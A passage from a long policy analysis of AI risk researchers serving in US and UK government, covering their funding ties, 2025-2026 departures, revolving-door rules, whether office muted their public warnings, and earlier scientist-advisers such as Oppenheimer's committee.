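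Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones. This was true of the reporting duties in Biden's order, which applied only to models trained with more computing power than any publicly known model had used. A licensing system with a lower threshold could have done what Raji feared. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress to require licences, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark objected that licensing "looks like picking winners".

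Moskovitz promised to give any return from Anthropic to philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. That weakens the argument that he was motivated by personal greed. But AI safety funding is still partly tied to AI companies, since Stan reported that the next wave of money depended on their stock market listings. Researchers can hold sincere views about AI even when their future funding depends on the success of the companies they want governments to control.

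### How other interests place people

Technology companies and investors have used the same methods, often with more success. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was a main backer of a programme that placed at least 24 fellows in government, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. Some of his associates worked in the White House science office when it was concerned with algorithmic discrimination. So paid placements have also supported work on the present-day harms that critics of AI risk researchers want governments to prioritise.

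Under Trump, investors have held more senior posts than any AI risk researcher has. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted. The White House gave him waivers from conflict-of-interest law so that he could work on policy while keeping some investments. Sriram Krishnan, another AI adviser, and Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force both came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. After Sacks left and Krishnan prepared to go, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on their work inside the White House, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). In Britain, Matt Clifford, Leung's predecessor as the Prime Minister's AI adviser, had co-founded a company that invests in start-ups.

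These comparisons make it hard to treat donor-funded AI staff as a unique abuse, but they don't excuse poor disclosure by Open Philanthropy. An investor's stake is easy to recognise, whereas a senator may not know who ultimately pays for a fellow.

### Intention, means and effect

There is good evidence that the movement wanted to get people concerned about AI risk into government. Its job board openly advertised the federal AI post as a way to have a "direct high impact on an important cause". This does not show that the movement wanted to control those people once they were there, and no published instruction from a donor to an official or fellow supports that stronger charge.

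The network's methods are also well documented, but they varied by institution. In Congress and some agencies, donors funded the people who did the work. At the testing institutes, donors had mostly funded earlier research and training, and the government did the hiring. Critics who describe a single pipeline tend to use the evidence about Congress to explain appointments at the institutes.

The weakest evidence is for the network's effect on policy. RAND's drafts probably shaped parts of Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked. The licensing plan failed even though one of its sponsors had a Horizon fellow. By 2026 a connection with the network could lose someone a government job. Collin Burns apparently lost his post because of his tie to Anthropic, which suggests that the network could not place its people at will.

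## What do the departures of 2025 and 2026 show?

The departures of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence that AI risk researchers lost influence. Most of the well-known people who left government AI posts were not AI risk researchers, and several left because Joe Biden's term ended. As a group, they had stayed about as long as such officials usually do. The more serious loss was in London, where several members of the British institute's alignment team joined its chief scientist in a new organisation.

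### Who left and where they went

The table covers people who left voluntarily or when a government left office. It therefore omits Collin Burns, whom the Trump administration dropped within days, and Chris Fall, whose resignation nobody has fully explained. An asterisk marks an AI risk researcher.

| Name | Post | Start | End | Months served | Reason given | Next job | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
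| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of US AISI | February 2024 | February 2025 | 12 | None | Head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic | None named at the time |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser for AI | June 2023 | January 2025 | 19 | Biden's term ended | Assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University | David Sacks, in a different post |
| Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator at the National Security Council | 2021 | 2025 | About 48 | Biden's term ended | Head of national security policy at Anthropic | Unclear |
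| Matt Clifford | Prime Minister's AI adviser | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 | Personal reasons | Managing director at Anthropic, from September 2026 | Jade Leung |
| Geoffrey Irving* | Research director, then chief scientist, of UK AISI | April 2024 | Announced May 2026 | 25 | Family reasons | Co-founder of Resolution, a research non-profit | Unclear |
| Jade Leung* | Chief technology officer of UK AISI; Prime Minister's AI adviser | Autumn 2023; August 2025 | September 2026 | About 35; 13 | Personal circumstances | Two part-time advisory roles and a fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution | Unclear |

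Only two of the six people who left, Irving and Leung, meet the definition of an AI risk researcher. When Kelly became director, TIME described her as a former economic policy adviser to Biden. Buchanan had written three books on AI, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. After leaving, he argued that the United States should have certain military uses of AI "before China does, full stop", as quoted in Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025). Chhabra, who had a similar focus, led work on export controls and on technological competition with China, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. Clifford was an investor and entrepreneur.

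Less famous people left too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* announced that Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on strategy at the British institute for two years, would run the foundation from October 2026. The institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in that time. An organisation of that size regularly loses people, and a handful of known departures is too few to calculate how many leave.

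### Why they left

A new American president replaces nearly all of the last one's political staff. Buchanan and Chhabra would have lost their posts in January 2025 whether they had changed many decisions or none, so their exits barely help to distinguish influence from access. Paul Christiano, who held a technical post at the same institute as Kelly, apparently stayed. This is more informative, because one would expect it if the Trump administration mainly wanted expertise.

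Kelly probably belongs with Buchanan and Chhabra. She left within weeks of Trump's inauguration, when his plans for the institute were still unknown, and did not respond to a request for comment, according to Insurance Journal. In her farewell post she called the institute's future "bright".

Removal is better evidence that appointments are a sign of access, because it shows that a post depended on the goodwill of people higher up. Burns is the only clear case of removal, and he lost his job before he could have influenced anything.

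Personal reasons for leaving are the hardest to interpret. They are often true, but officials also cite them to avoid describing a quarrel. What people did next is a partial check on the reason they gave. Clifford joined Anthropic more than a year after leaving Downing Street, so a job there is unlikely to have been his reason for going.

The timing of Leung's departure does fit the view that these appointments are a sign of access. She had been Keir Starmer's adviser, and she gave up the role about two months after Andy Burnham replaced him. But Burnham kept her on in two advisory roles and said in the Cabinet Office announcement that he was "delighted" she would continue. A prime minister gives up little by granting advisory titles, though, and someone who works part-time will probably see less of him. Her case is therefore not good evidence that she lost access.

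Irving's reasons are better documented. He announced his departure while Starmer was still in office, so the change of prime minister does not explain it. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the institute his favourite job so far and wrote that the friction of working inside government had in many ways fallen. He said that good results had earned the staff more freedom, which helped them get more results, and he mentioned "lots of access to very senior government decision makers". He was recruiting a successor at the time and planned to remain an adviser, so he had reason to describe the institute favourably. But he also urged his peers to apply for his job, which he probably would not have done if ministers had stopped listening to him.

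Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had joined because he thought coordination on AI safety was important and short of resources. Two years later he wrote that his reasons for joining still held. When an interviewer for 80,000 Hours introduced him as having advised the government, he objected that he had been "part of the government".

### Better offers

None of the six said they left for a better offer, although other employers wanted them. Kelly (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that she was drawn to Anthropic by the idea that AI should benefit more than the richest organisations. This explains why she chose the company, but not whether she would have stayed in government under another president.

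Family reasons explain Irving's move to California better than they explain the work he chose to do there. He had assumed that taking a government job meant giving up technical safety research, because he thought most of it belonged inside AI companies. At the institute he came to believe that independent researchers could do far more than he had expected. Resolution, his attempt to act on that belief, studies how to align superintelligent AI and emphasizes mathematical theory more than the companies do.

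Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, soon gave Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The remaining $108 million is more than the British institute's annual budget, although it may have to last several years. Resolution pays well above the norms for non-profits and universities but does not match the shares that leading AI companies offer.

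The money probably did not cause Irving's departure, since Resolution was still hoping to raise its first $100 million to $150 million when it launched. But the money could make it harder for the institute to keep or replace his colleagues. Resolution's founding team includes Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team, which had run the £30 million Alignment Project, and more of that team's researchers were joining. Donors' money helped these researchers leave government, whereas critics of the effective altruist network had described it helping people enter.

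The British institute's mark for survival is therefore worth watching, since it rests partly on the institute's alignment research. The mark should fall if the institute does not rebuild the team. The government could still read the published results of people who have left, but it would have fewer staff able to explain them to a minister.

### Did they leave unusually fast?

Two years is a fair benchmark for time in post in both countries. Studies have generally found that Senate-confirmed American political appointees stay in a post for two to two and a half years. Senior British civil servants also tend to change posts after about two years, though most move to another government job. Neither group is an exact match for specialist advisers, who often work part-time or on short contracts.

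The six people in the table served a median of 22 months, which is close to normal. This figure uses Leung's time as chief technology officer and is sensitive to who is included.

| Group | Median months served |
|---|---|
| The six people in the table | 22 |
| The same six, using Leung's time as the Prime Minister's adviser | 16 |
| The six plus Burns and Fall | 15.5 |
| Irving and Leung only | 30 |

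The two AI risk researchers stayed longer than both the group as a whole and the usual two years. Two people are far too few for a reliable comparison, but their tenures don't support the idea that such researchers leave government early.

The figures also probably understate how long people stay, because they cover only people who left. Christiano had served about 29 months by September 2026 and was apparently still in his post. A fair estimate would include him and the many evaluators who have never made the news. Elections also cut some terms short. Biden's term had less than a year left when his administration named Kelly, so she could have served a normal term only if Trump had kept her on.

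Turnover looks much worse for the director of the American institute. At least three people were chosen for that job between February 2024 and July 2026, and one of them never properly started. This makes it hard for the institute to plan its work, whatever its directors think about catastrophic risk.

### The move to Anthropic

The two AI risk researchers among the six chose a non-profit and part-time public roles. Three of the other four now work for Anthropic. Companies seem to have wanted these former officials for their knowledge of government, since AI risk researchers with technical skills had often worked at the companies before joining government.

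Chhabra's new job is close to his old one. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* previewed his testimony to a Senate subcommittee about advanced chips and competition with China. He planned to say that the Biden administration, in which he had led policy on export controls, had not acted decisively or fast enough. By February 2026 he was also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). He supported restricting chip exports to China before he joined Anthropic, which also supports such controls. Because his views and his employer's interests coincide, his statements in favour of controls can't show which of the two he is acting on.

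Clifford's move to Anthropic caused more trouble. He had written the British government's AI action plan and still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. At Anthropic he would lead work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy team of 70, according to The Stack. He meant to keep the ARIA post, and a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards. According to Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, that arrangement ended within five days, after MPs objected. *The Guardian* reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but he presented leaving as his own decision.

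Darling (2026) set out the critics' case in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. British start-ups would be competing for government contracts against a man who had got to know senior ministers and officials by promising to champion those start-ups. Clifford would also stay on as ARIA's interim chair for another six months and see confidential information about companies that Anthropic might want to buy. The investigative outlet Democracy for Sale had already reported that an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years went to American technology firms and venture capital groups. Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. He said he chose Anthropic because people everywhere want real agency over how AI is used, and the company takes this seriously.

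His case is a poor guide to the motives of AI risk researchers, but it does affect how their advice is received. Ministers who have seen one adviser join an AI company may wonder whether the next is looking for a job there, and give the advice less weight.

### Waiting periods

Neither country stops former officials from joining an AI company. The rules mainly restrict what they may do for it.

British ministers and the most senior officials must seek advice before taking an outside job within two years of leaving government. The usual condition is a ban on lobbying the government for up to two years. According to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*, the advisory committee on business appointments imposed such bans on Rishi Sunak, who advises Anthropic and Microsoft, and on his former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, who runs external affairs at Anthropic.

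The government abolished that committee in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving officials and special advisers, and the Prime Minister's adviser on ministerial standards took over those involving ministers. Departments handle most cases involving junior staff themselves. A minister who seriously breaks the rules may have to give up severance pay, but the rules are not criminal law.

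American restrictions are narrower, but breaking them is a crime. Former officials may never represent someone else before the federal government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally worked on. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for one year, and the most senior face a two-year ban. Biden had made his appointees promise to wait longer, but Trump revoked the order requiring that promise on his first day back in office. Kelly's institute signed a testing agreement with Anthropic in 2024. If she worked on it herself, she could probably never represent the company to the government on that agreement. She could still manage the company's projects with charities, which is what her job involves.

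Transparency campaigners have long complained that such rules are weak because they leave out most of what makes a former official useful. Someone who may not phone a minister can still tell colleagues how the minister thinks and which official to call. City AM, in defending these hires, perhaps unintentionally supports the complaint. It argues that companies want more than access and will pay for someone who has seen decisions being made, because AI rules are still being written and misjudging a government's mood could lose them billions of pounds.

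The best argument against stricter rules is that they could make it harder to recruit technical staff. A two-year ban on working for any AI company would cost a former minister some income, but it could shut a model evaluator out of much of the profession. Evaluators already take a large pay cut to work for the state, and many would refuse if they could not go back. Banning lobbying and publishing an assessment of each move would address most of the concern about Clifford without driving these staff away. MPs have asked to see the assessments in his case.

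### What happens to access when the patron leaves?

"Revolving Door Lobbyists", a 2012 paper in the *American Economic Review* by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, measured how much a connection to one politician can be worth to an American lobbyist. They used lobbying records from 1998 to 2008 to follow lobbyists who had once worked for members of Congress. When a senator left office, they compared the change in revenue of that senator's former staff with that of other lobbyists.

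A lobbyist's revenue fell by about 24%, or roughly $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist in the study, when a senator they were connected to left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it did not continue an earlier decline. It also appeared in the few cases where the senator left unexpectedly. A senator's departure does not change what a lobbyist knows about tax law, so the lost revenue was most likely payment for the connection.

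The result supports the idea that access that depends on one patron can shrink suddenly. But the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which must have come partly from expertise and partly from connections to other people.

By contrast, Sunak and Starmer, the two prime ministers Clifford had served, were both out of office when Anthropic hired him. His connections to them had already lost much of their value, so the company presumably wanted his knowledge of government, or his ties to ministers and officials who had stayed.

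The comparison works less well for researchers inside a government. Lobbyists' revenue measures what clients will pay, not whether a law changed. A retiring senator's office also closes, whereas a new prime minister inherits the institution the researchers work for, along with its staff and its agreements with companies. And the researchers' expertise becomes outdated faster than a tax lobbyist's. An evaluator who leaves the British institute loses early access to new models, so his knowledge of what they can do may be out of date within a year or two, even if ministers still take his calls.

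## Does a government post moderate what AI risk researchers say?

A government post probably does moderate what researchers say, though it seems to affect some kinds of statement more than others. Geoffrey Irving is the clearest case. As chief scientist of the British institute, he described the danger in detail but would not give a probability of disaster or say how soon it might come. Shortly after leaving, he gave a rough date for superintelligence and called for a slowdown. The public record on other appointees is less complete, and most of it has several possible explanations.

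### Why an official might sound milder

Legal limits on what officials may say are the simplest explanation for any moderation in what researchers say. These limits should take effect on the first day of the job, ease soon after the job ends, and apply to everyone with the same employment status.

Governments might also choose people who were already moderate. These appointees would sound milder than researchers outside government, but their tone would not change when they took the post.

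New information could change an appointee's mind. Someone who tests unreleased models may find the danger smaller or larger than she had feared, and would still think so after leaving.

A researcher may also hold back to keep her government post, even where the rules would let her speak. This caution should depend on how secure she feels and who her patron is. It could continue after she leaves if she hopes for another post.

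### What the rules allow

The Civil Service Code commits British officials to integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. They may not disclose official information without authority, and they must keep ministers' confidence while remaining able to serve a future government of another party. Under a separate management code, they need their department's approval for public statements that draw on their official experience. Neither code mentions forecasts of an AI catastrophe, but a chief scientist has good reason not to offer a personal guess, because a newspaper could easily report it as the government's estimate.

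American federal employees have somewhat more freedom to speak as private citizens. When they comment on public matters, courts weigh their interest in speaking against the agency's interest in doing its work. But in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect statements that employees make as part of their official duties. Ethics rules also bar them from using non-public information for private gain and from accepting most outside payments for speaking or writing about their official work. An evaluator at CAISI could probably give a podcast his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, though his managers might still dislike it.

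Both systems allow officials to give some kinds of warning. American law protects many disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and British officials can take concerns about breaches of their code to the Civil Service Commission. These routes are more useful to an official with evidence of a particular danger than to one who believes that AI in general will lead to disaster.

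The rules also vary with the type of post. As chair, Ian Hogarth was subject to a code for board members of public bodies. David Krueger worked with the 2023 taskforce in a "consultative role", according to Computer Weekly. Legal limits are therefore a more plausible explanation for any public restraint by Irving and Paul Christiano, who took staff jobs.

### What Irving would not say

In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (1 March 2026), the host asked whether Irving's doubts about current safety methods implied at least a 10% chance of doom. Irving declined to answer, explaining that he avoided giving numbers "as a civil servant". He put significant weight on fast progress but would not give exact timelines.

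On 29 June, after leaving the institute, Irving recorded an interview that 80,000 Hours published as *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026). The table compares the two interviews with his essays on joining and leaving the institute.

| Subject | On joining, 2024 | In office, 2026 | After leaving, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Progress is too slow, but good solutions will come with enough time | The methods could all fail for the same reason | The companies' plans could work but look "very dicey" |
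| Arrival of superintelligence | No date | Possibly fast, but no date | Most likely within two to three years |
| Role of governments | Help developers coordinate on safer actions | A "critical role" in how AI develops | Slow development down "now" |

Irving's account of the technical danger changed little, and his government post did not stop him from making an alarming claim in public. While still a civil servant, he told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody could be confident the developers' plan for controlling advanced AI would work until it had already worked.

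Irving's date and his call for a slowdown were new. A change of mind could partly explain them, since the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model between the two interviews. But in March he had said he was withholding a view on timing, so at least some of the difference came from what he was willing to say. His basic pessimism was also much older than the job. He told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei had disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about whether a model's good behaviour would carry over as it became more capable. Amodei expected that it would, and Irving was less sure.

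The call for a slowdown also follows naturally from his 2024 essay. Irving wrote there that every existing safety method still had major milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and that the field needed "sufficient time" to reach them. Someone who believes that and expects superintelligence within three years has an obvious reason to want development to slow down. The forecast connects the essay's argument to the call for a slowdown, and he would not give it while in office.

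The explanation that he was cautious to keep a role fits less well, because he spoke bluntly even though he planned to keep advising the institute. But his new job complicates the comparison, because he now runs a non-profit that raises money to align superintelligence, and donors are more likely to fund that work if they think superintelligence is close. He may well have said in June exactly what he had believed in March, but founders have incentives that can affect their public statements, as officials do.

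### Hogarth, Krueger and Christiano

A preference for moderates does not explain Hogarth's appointment well. *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), published in April 2023, two months before he became chair, describes his "deep fear" about where the technology was going. He had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also floated a scheme he called the Island, under which researchers could try to build "God-like" AI only inside one highly secure facility, and any attempt elsewhere would be a crime.

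By September, Ian Hogarth was talking about what the state could build. Sam Altman had suggested that the public sector lacked the will to lead on innovation, and Hogarth's taskforce replied in its first progress report, published by the UK government, that it had "an abundance of will". In TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, an interview before the Bletchley summit, he called the taskforce "the most significant effort globally, in any nation-state, at tackling AI safety".

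These remarks sound milder than the essay mainly because they are about something else. A chair has to recruit staff and reassure ministers, so he talks about his organisation, and he can do that while being as afraid as before. In May 2026 he told The Star that selling his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest had been "expensive" but right. The company had been worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion. His view that the sale was right suggests that he still thinks the work matters, though it doesn't show how likely he now thinks a catastrophe is.

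Hogarth also had some reason to be cautious, because ministers regularly had to decide whether to keep him. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) shows that his first term lasted 18 months and the next about a year. He was still chair in May 2026, so it was too early to tell whether his tone would change back after he left.

Krueger worked in government but left little public record from that time. He had been warning about extinction for about a decade, and in 2023 he initiated the one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk "a global priority". Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger left the British institute in early 2024 after six months. He has since called many of the methods "silly" and "BS", although it is not entirely clear whether he meant the institute's or the whole field's. He also considers human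 extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

By January 2026, Krueger was giving extinction risk even higher priority. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) put reducing that risk ahead of every other kind of resilience. He had also founded a campaign group, Evitable, and his essay *AI is not inevitable* proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

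Krueger was already outspoken before he joined the taskforce, so his stronger demands afterwards don't necessarily mean that the post had kept him quiet. His demands may have grown because AI advanced, because of what he saw inside government, or because a campaigner needs a clear demand. His best-known technical criticism doesn't depend on inside knowledge either. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The British institute had said much the same in 2023, when it explained that its tests did not certify any system as safe. The institute treats this as a limit of testing, but Krueger also considers it a reason to stop building such systems.

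Christiano's case offers little evidence, because he does not appear to have published a new estimate of takeover risk since joining the American institute. Before his appointment, he said on a podcast that the risk of a takeover that killed much of humanity was 10% to 20%, according to Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. That spring he also published his 22% estimate for a takeover. The institute's main guidance from his first year dealt with people misusing models, but it was an official document and is weak evidence of his own opinions.

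His silence is consistent with almost any explanation. He may think the rules forbid a new estimate, he may not want to draw the attention of an administration that mocks "doomers", or he may have nothing new to say. When he published his numbers, he warned that his answer could be 50% one day and 33% or 66% on others, often without any new evidence. Even if he now published a figure of 15%, it would be hard to tell whether he had changed his mind or his estimate had just fluctuated as usual.

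Another possibility is that the most alarmed researchers tend to leave first, so those who remain sound moderate even if none of them has toned down what they say. Krueger, who thinks extinction more likely than not, left after six months, while Christiano, who put the chance of a takeover at 22%, apparently stayed for more than two years. Two people are too few to show this pattern, and Krueger may have left for reasons other than his view of the danger.

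### Bengio's two voices

Yoshua Bengio has held several government-backed roles without becoming noticeably quieter about AI risk. He signed the same pause letter as Hogarth in March 2023, and Britain asked him to chair the International AI Safety Report later that year. In June 2025, while still chair, he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI systems that cannot pursue goals of their own. That October he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

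His February 2026 report was far more cautious than what he said in his own name, because its rules limited what he could write as chair. The AI Security Institute still listed him on its advisory board after Adam Beaumont became interim director in late 2025, so he evidently had not lost that seat by being outspoken.

Bengio's example and Irving's bluntness as a departing adviser both suggest that being employed by a government restricts public speech more than being associated with one. But Bengio's example is a poor guide to how freely others could speak, because a government that dropped him would lose more prestige than he would. If a 30-year-old evaluator signed the same call, her colleagues might stop trusting her test results.

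### What a proper study would need

A proper study would collect all of each appointee's public statements, perhaps from two years before the appointment to two years after the departure. Researchers would remove names, dates and job titles, and at least two people would score each statement independently. They would give separate scores for how severe, how likely and how soon the danger sounds, and for what the speaker wants done. In Irving's case, a single score for "alarm" would hide that some of these changed and others didn't.

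The study would also need a comparison group of researchers who stayed outside government but had similar seniority, expertise and earlier views. The best matches would be people who declined a similar post or lost one for unrelated reasons. Collin Burns, whom the Commerce Department chose and then dropped within days, is close to such a case.

The comparison group matters because opinion moved while these people were in office. Krueger told the Canadian committee that he had seen more researchers become concerned over time. Suppose that, on an invented ten-point scale of alarm, appointees fall from 7 to 6 after taking office while similar outsiders rise from 7 to 8. If the appointees would otherwise have followed the outsiders, the post lowered their alarm by two points, since (6 − 7) − (8 − 7) = −2. If both groups had risen by a point, the post would have had no measurable effect, even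 though the appointees sounded more alarmed than before.

The study should measure silence separately, because an official who gives no interviews produces no statements to score, and leaving her out would miss the strongest form of moderation. It should also compare statements made in similar settings, since people speak more freely on a three-hour podcast than in a recruitment essay on a government website.

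The interviews and articles about these four appointees cite no study of this kind, though one may exist. Without one, the evidence supports only the conclusion that at least one senior official withheld opinions because of his job and shared some of them soon after leaving. The cases of four well-known men cannot show how common this is among the hundreds of people who have worked at these institutes.

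### What public silence leaves out

An adviser who says nothing in public may be telling ministers what he used to tell newspapers. Robert Oppenheimer's 1949 advice against the hydrogen bomb was secret at the time. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that much of the AI Security Institute's activity took place "behind the scenes", and he assured readers that it was happening. The Star reported that the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Officials also keep quiet about the government itself. The institute's May 2024 progress report left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

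It is just as possible that an adviser softens his views in private too, perhaps because colleagues have stopped taking the stronger version seriously, and people who weren't present would not know.

Public tone can even be misleading evidence of influence. Researchers whom ministers listen to have less need to speak to the press, and those whom ministers ignore may go public because nothing else has worked, so an adviser who says little in public could be the more influential one. Minutes, emails and ministers' recollections would be better evidence than interviews, but they seldom become public while the people concerned are still in office.

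### A price or a loss?

People who defend moderation see it as a condition of being heard. Irving told 80,000 Hours that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When his institute presented its own research together with work by METR or Apollo Research, foreign officials took that work more seriously than if those groups had presented it alone. He had also met people inside government who doubted that loss of control was a real danger. Giving them test results was probably more useful than giving them his personal probability of doom, which would have started an argument about the number.

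Andy Burnham used a cautious letter for his warning in November 2026, which supports this view. He might have found a more alarming letter easier to ignore.

Critics reply that the public loses a warning from the people best placed to give it. Hogarth made this argument himself before he took office. At a dinner in February 2023, a researcher told him that human-level AI was "possible from now onwards", and Hogarth asked, "shouldn't you warn people about what's happening?" One could fairly ask an official the same question. The public may also take well-informed officials' silence as a sign that the government has the problem under control.

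How much the public loses when an official stops speaking openly depends on what the official knows. Bengio, Krueger and others outside government already say that AI could end humanity, so one more personal estimate would add little. But outsiders cannot replace the results of testing unreleased models. By this reasoning, the public loses far more when CAISI stops publishing its reports than when Christiano stops publishing his probability estimates.

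Whether access is worth a period of silence also depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Irving spent about two years in government before he spoke freely. If superintelligence is decades away, a two-year delay matters little, and the access he gained may have been well worth it. Krueger told the Canadian committee that superintelligence was about five years away and that international action would take time to arrange. Irving's forecast is two to three years. If he is right, a researcher who joined a government today and kept quiet for as long as he did would be free to speak at about the time superintelligence arrived.

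## What do earlier scientists in government suggest?

Earlier scientists who warned governments about a technology had a more lasting effect when their advice was written into law or made a condition of public funding than when it depended on one leader's attention. Four precedents, from nuclear weapons, presidential science advice, biology and climate change, support this, with exceptions. They are an imperfect guide to AI because in most of them the state owned or funded the technology at issue.

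### The atomic scientists

In May 1945 the American Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, began meeting with an Interim Committee on the atomic bomb. The four members of its Scientific Panel, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, were all leaders of the project building the bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Some of the scientific panel's colleagues had proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area first. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The Interim Committee agreed five days later, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office of scientific information. But the committee had already recommended dropping the bomb without warning on 1 June,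 so the panel mostly confirmed the committee's existing position.

The panel's other advice is a better test of its influence. Compton and colleagues wanted the United States to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and to invite their suggestions for cooperation, which would have meant giving up some secrecy in the middle of a war. The Interim Committee reduced this to a remark for President Truman to make to the Soviet Union at the Potsdam conference, where he told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual force. The scientists had made their advice easy to set aside by adding that they had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems.

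After the war, scientists got a more permanent position in government. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a General Advisory Committee of nine members, appointed by the president for six-year terms, to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development. The members chose Oppenheimer as their chairman. Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952) noted in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* that the Act did not specify how the committee should get information or decide which issues to take up.

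In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The commission asked the committee whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. Eight members met at the end of October, and none supported the effort, although they put the chance of success within five years at better than even (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the bomb could become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one.

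The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. The same report recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and urgent studies of how to produce more material for bombs. Oppenheimer rejected the claim people sometimes make that its members opposed only a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 he said of the majority's statement, "It opposed the program", according to Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, but he added that the opposition had not been meant as permanent.

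The committee's advice reached the president intact. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), three of the five commissioners sided with the committee's majority, and the chairman, David Lilienthal, told Truman that he substantially agreed with the majority's reasons. The memorandum also warned that members of a congressional committee had returned from the weapons laboratories enthusiastic about the bomb. The military wanted it too. Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) announced on 31 January that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

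Oppenheimer's term on the committee ended in 1952. Two years later the commission revoked his security clearance after a hearing where the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The commission's chairman was now Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had been willing to build the bomb. The final ruling relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations rather than his advice, but other advisers very likely took the case as a warning. The committee continued under Rabi, and Congress did not repeal its legal basis until 1977, according to *42 USC 2036*. That law had protected the committee for three decades but did not make its advice binding.

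### The President's Science Advisory Committee

President Eisenhower brought a committee of scientists into the White House in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Eisenhower Library describes a crisis of public confidence in American technology and fierce competition between the armed services for missile projects. Eisenhower needed technical advice from people outside the services. James Killian, the president of MIT, became his special assistant for science and chaired the committee.

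Its best-known success concerned nuclear tests. Early in 1958, a working group with members from the committee, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission could not agree on whether a halt to testing would give the United States a net military advantage, according to the group's report, published by the State Department. The science committee took up the question in April and concluded that a halt would preserve an American technical lead for at least several years.

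That month the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, cited the committee's view that suspending testing, with inspections, would serve American interests once the current series, HARDTACK, ended. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed, according to another State Department record. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend testing, and the American halt began on 31 October, the day after the last HARDTACK explosion. The timing closely matches the committee's advice, but the scientists were not the only source of pressure on Eisenhower. The Soviet Union had announced its own halt in March, and many Americans feared radioactive fallout.

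In *Letter From Killian to Herter*, Killian passed on the committee's conviction that the Geneva talks on test suspension had shown a need for better technical preparation. Underground explosions had proved harder to detect than the experts had assumed. The informal halt to testing ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

By 1969 the president, Richard Nixon, was less receptive to the committee. He had inherited a federal project to build a supersonic airliner, and he asked a panel of outside experts led by Richard Garwin, a physicist on the committee, to review it. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, reports that the panel recommended ending the development contracts, but Nixon continued the project and kept the panel's report secret.

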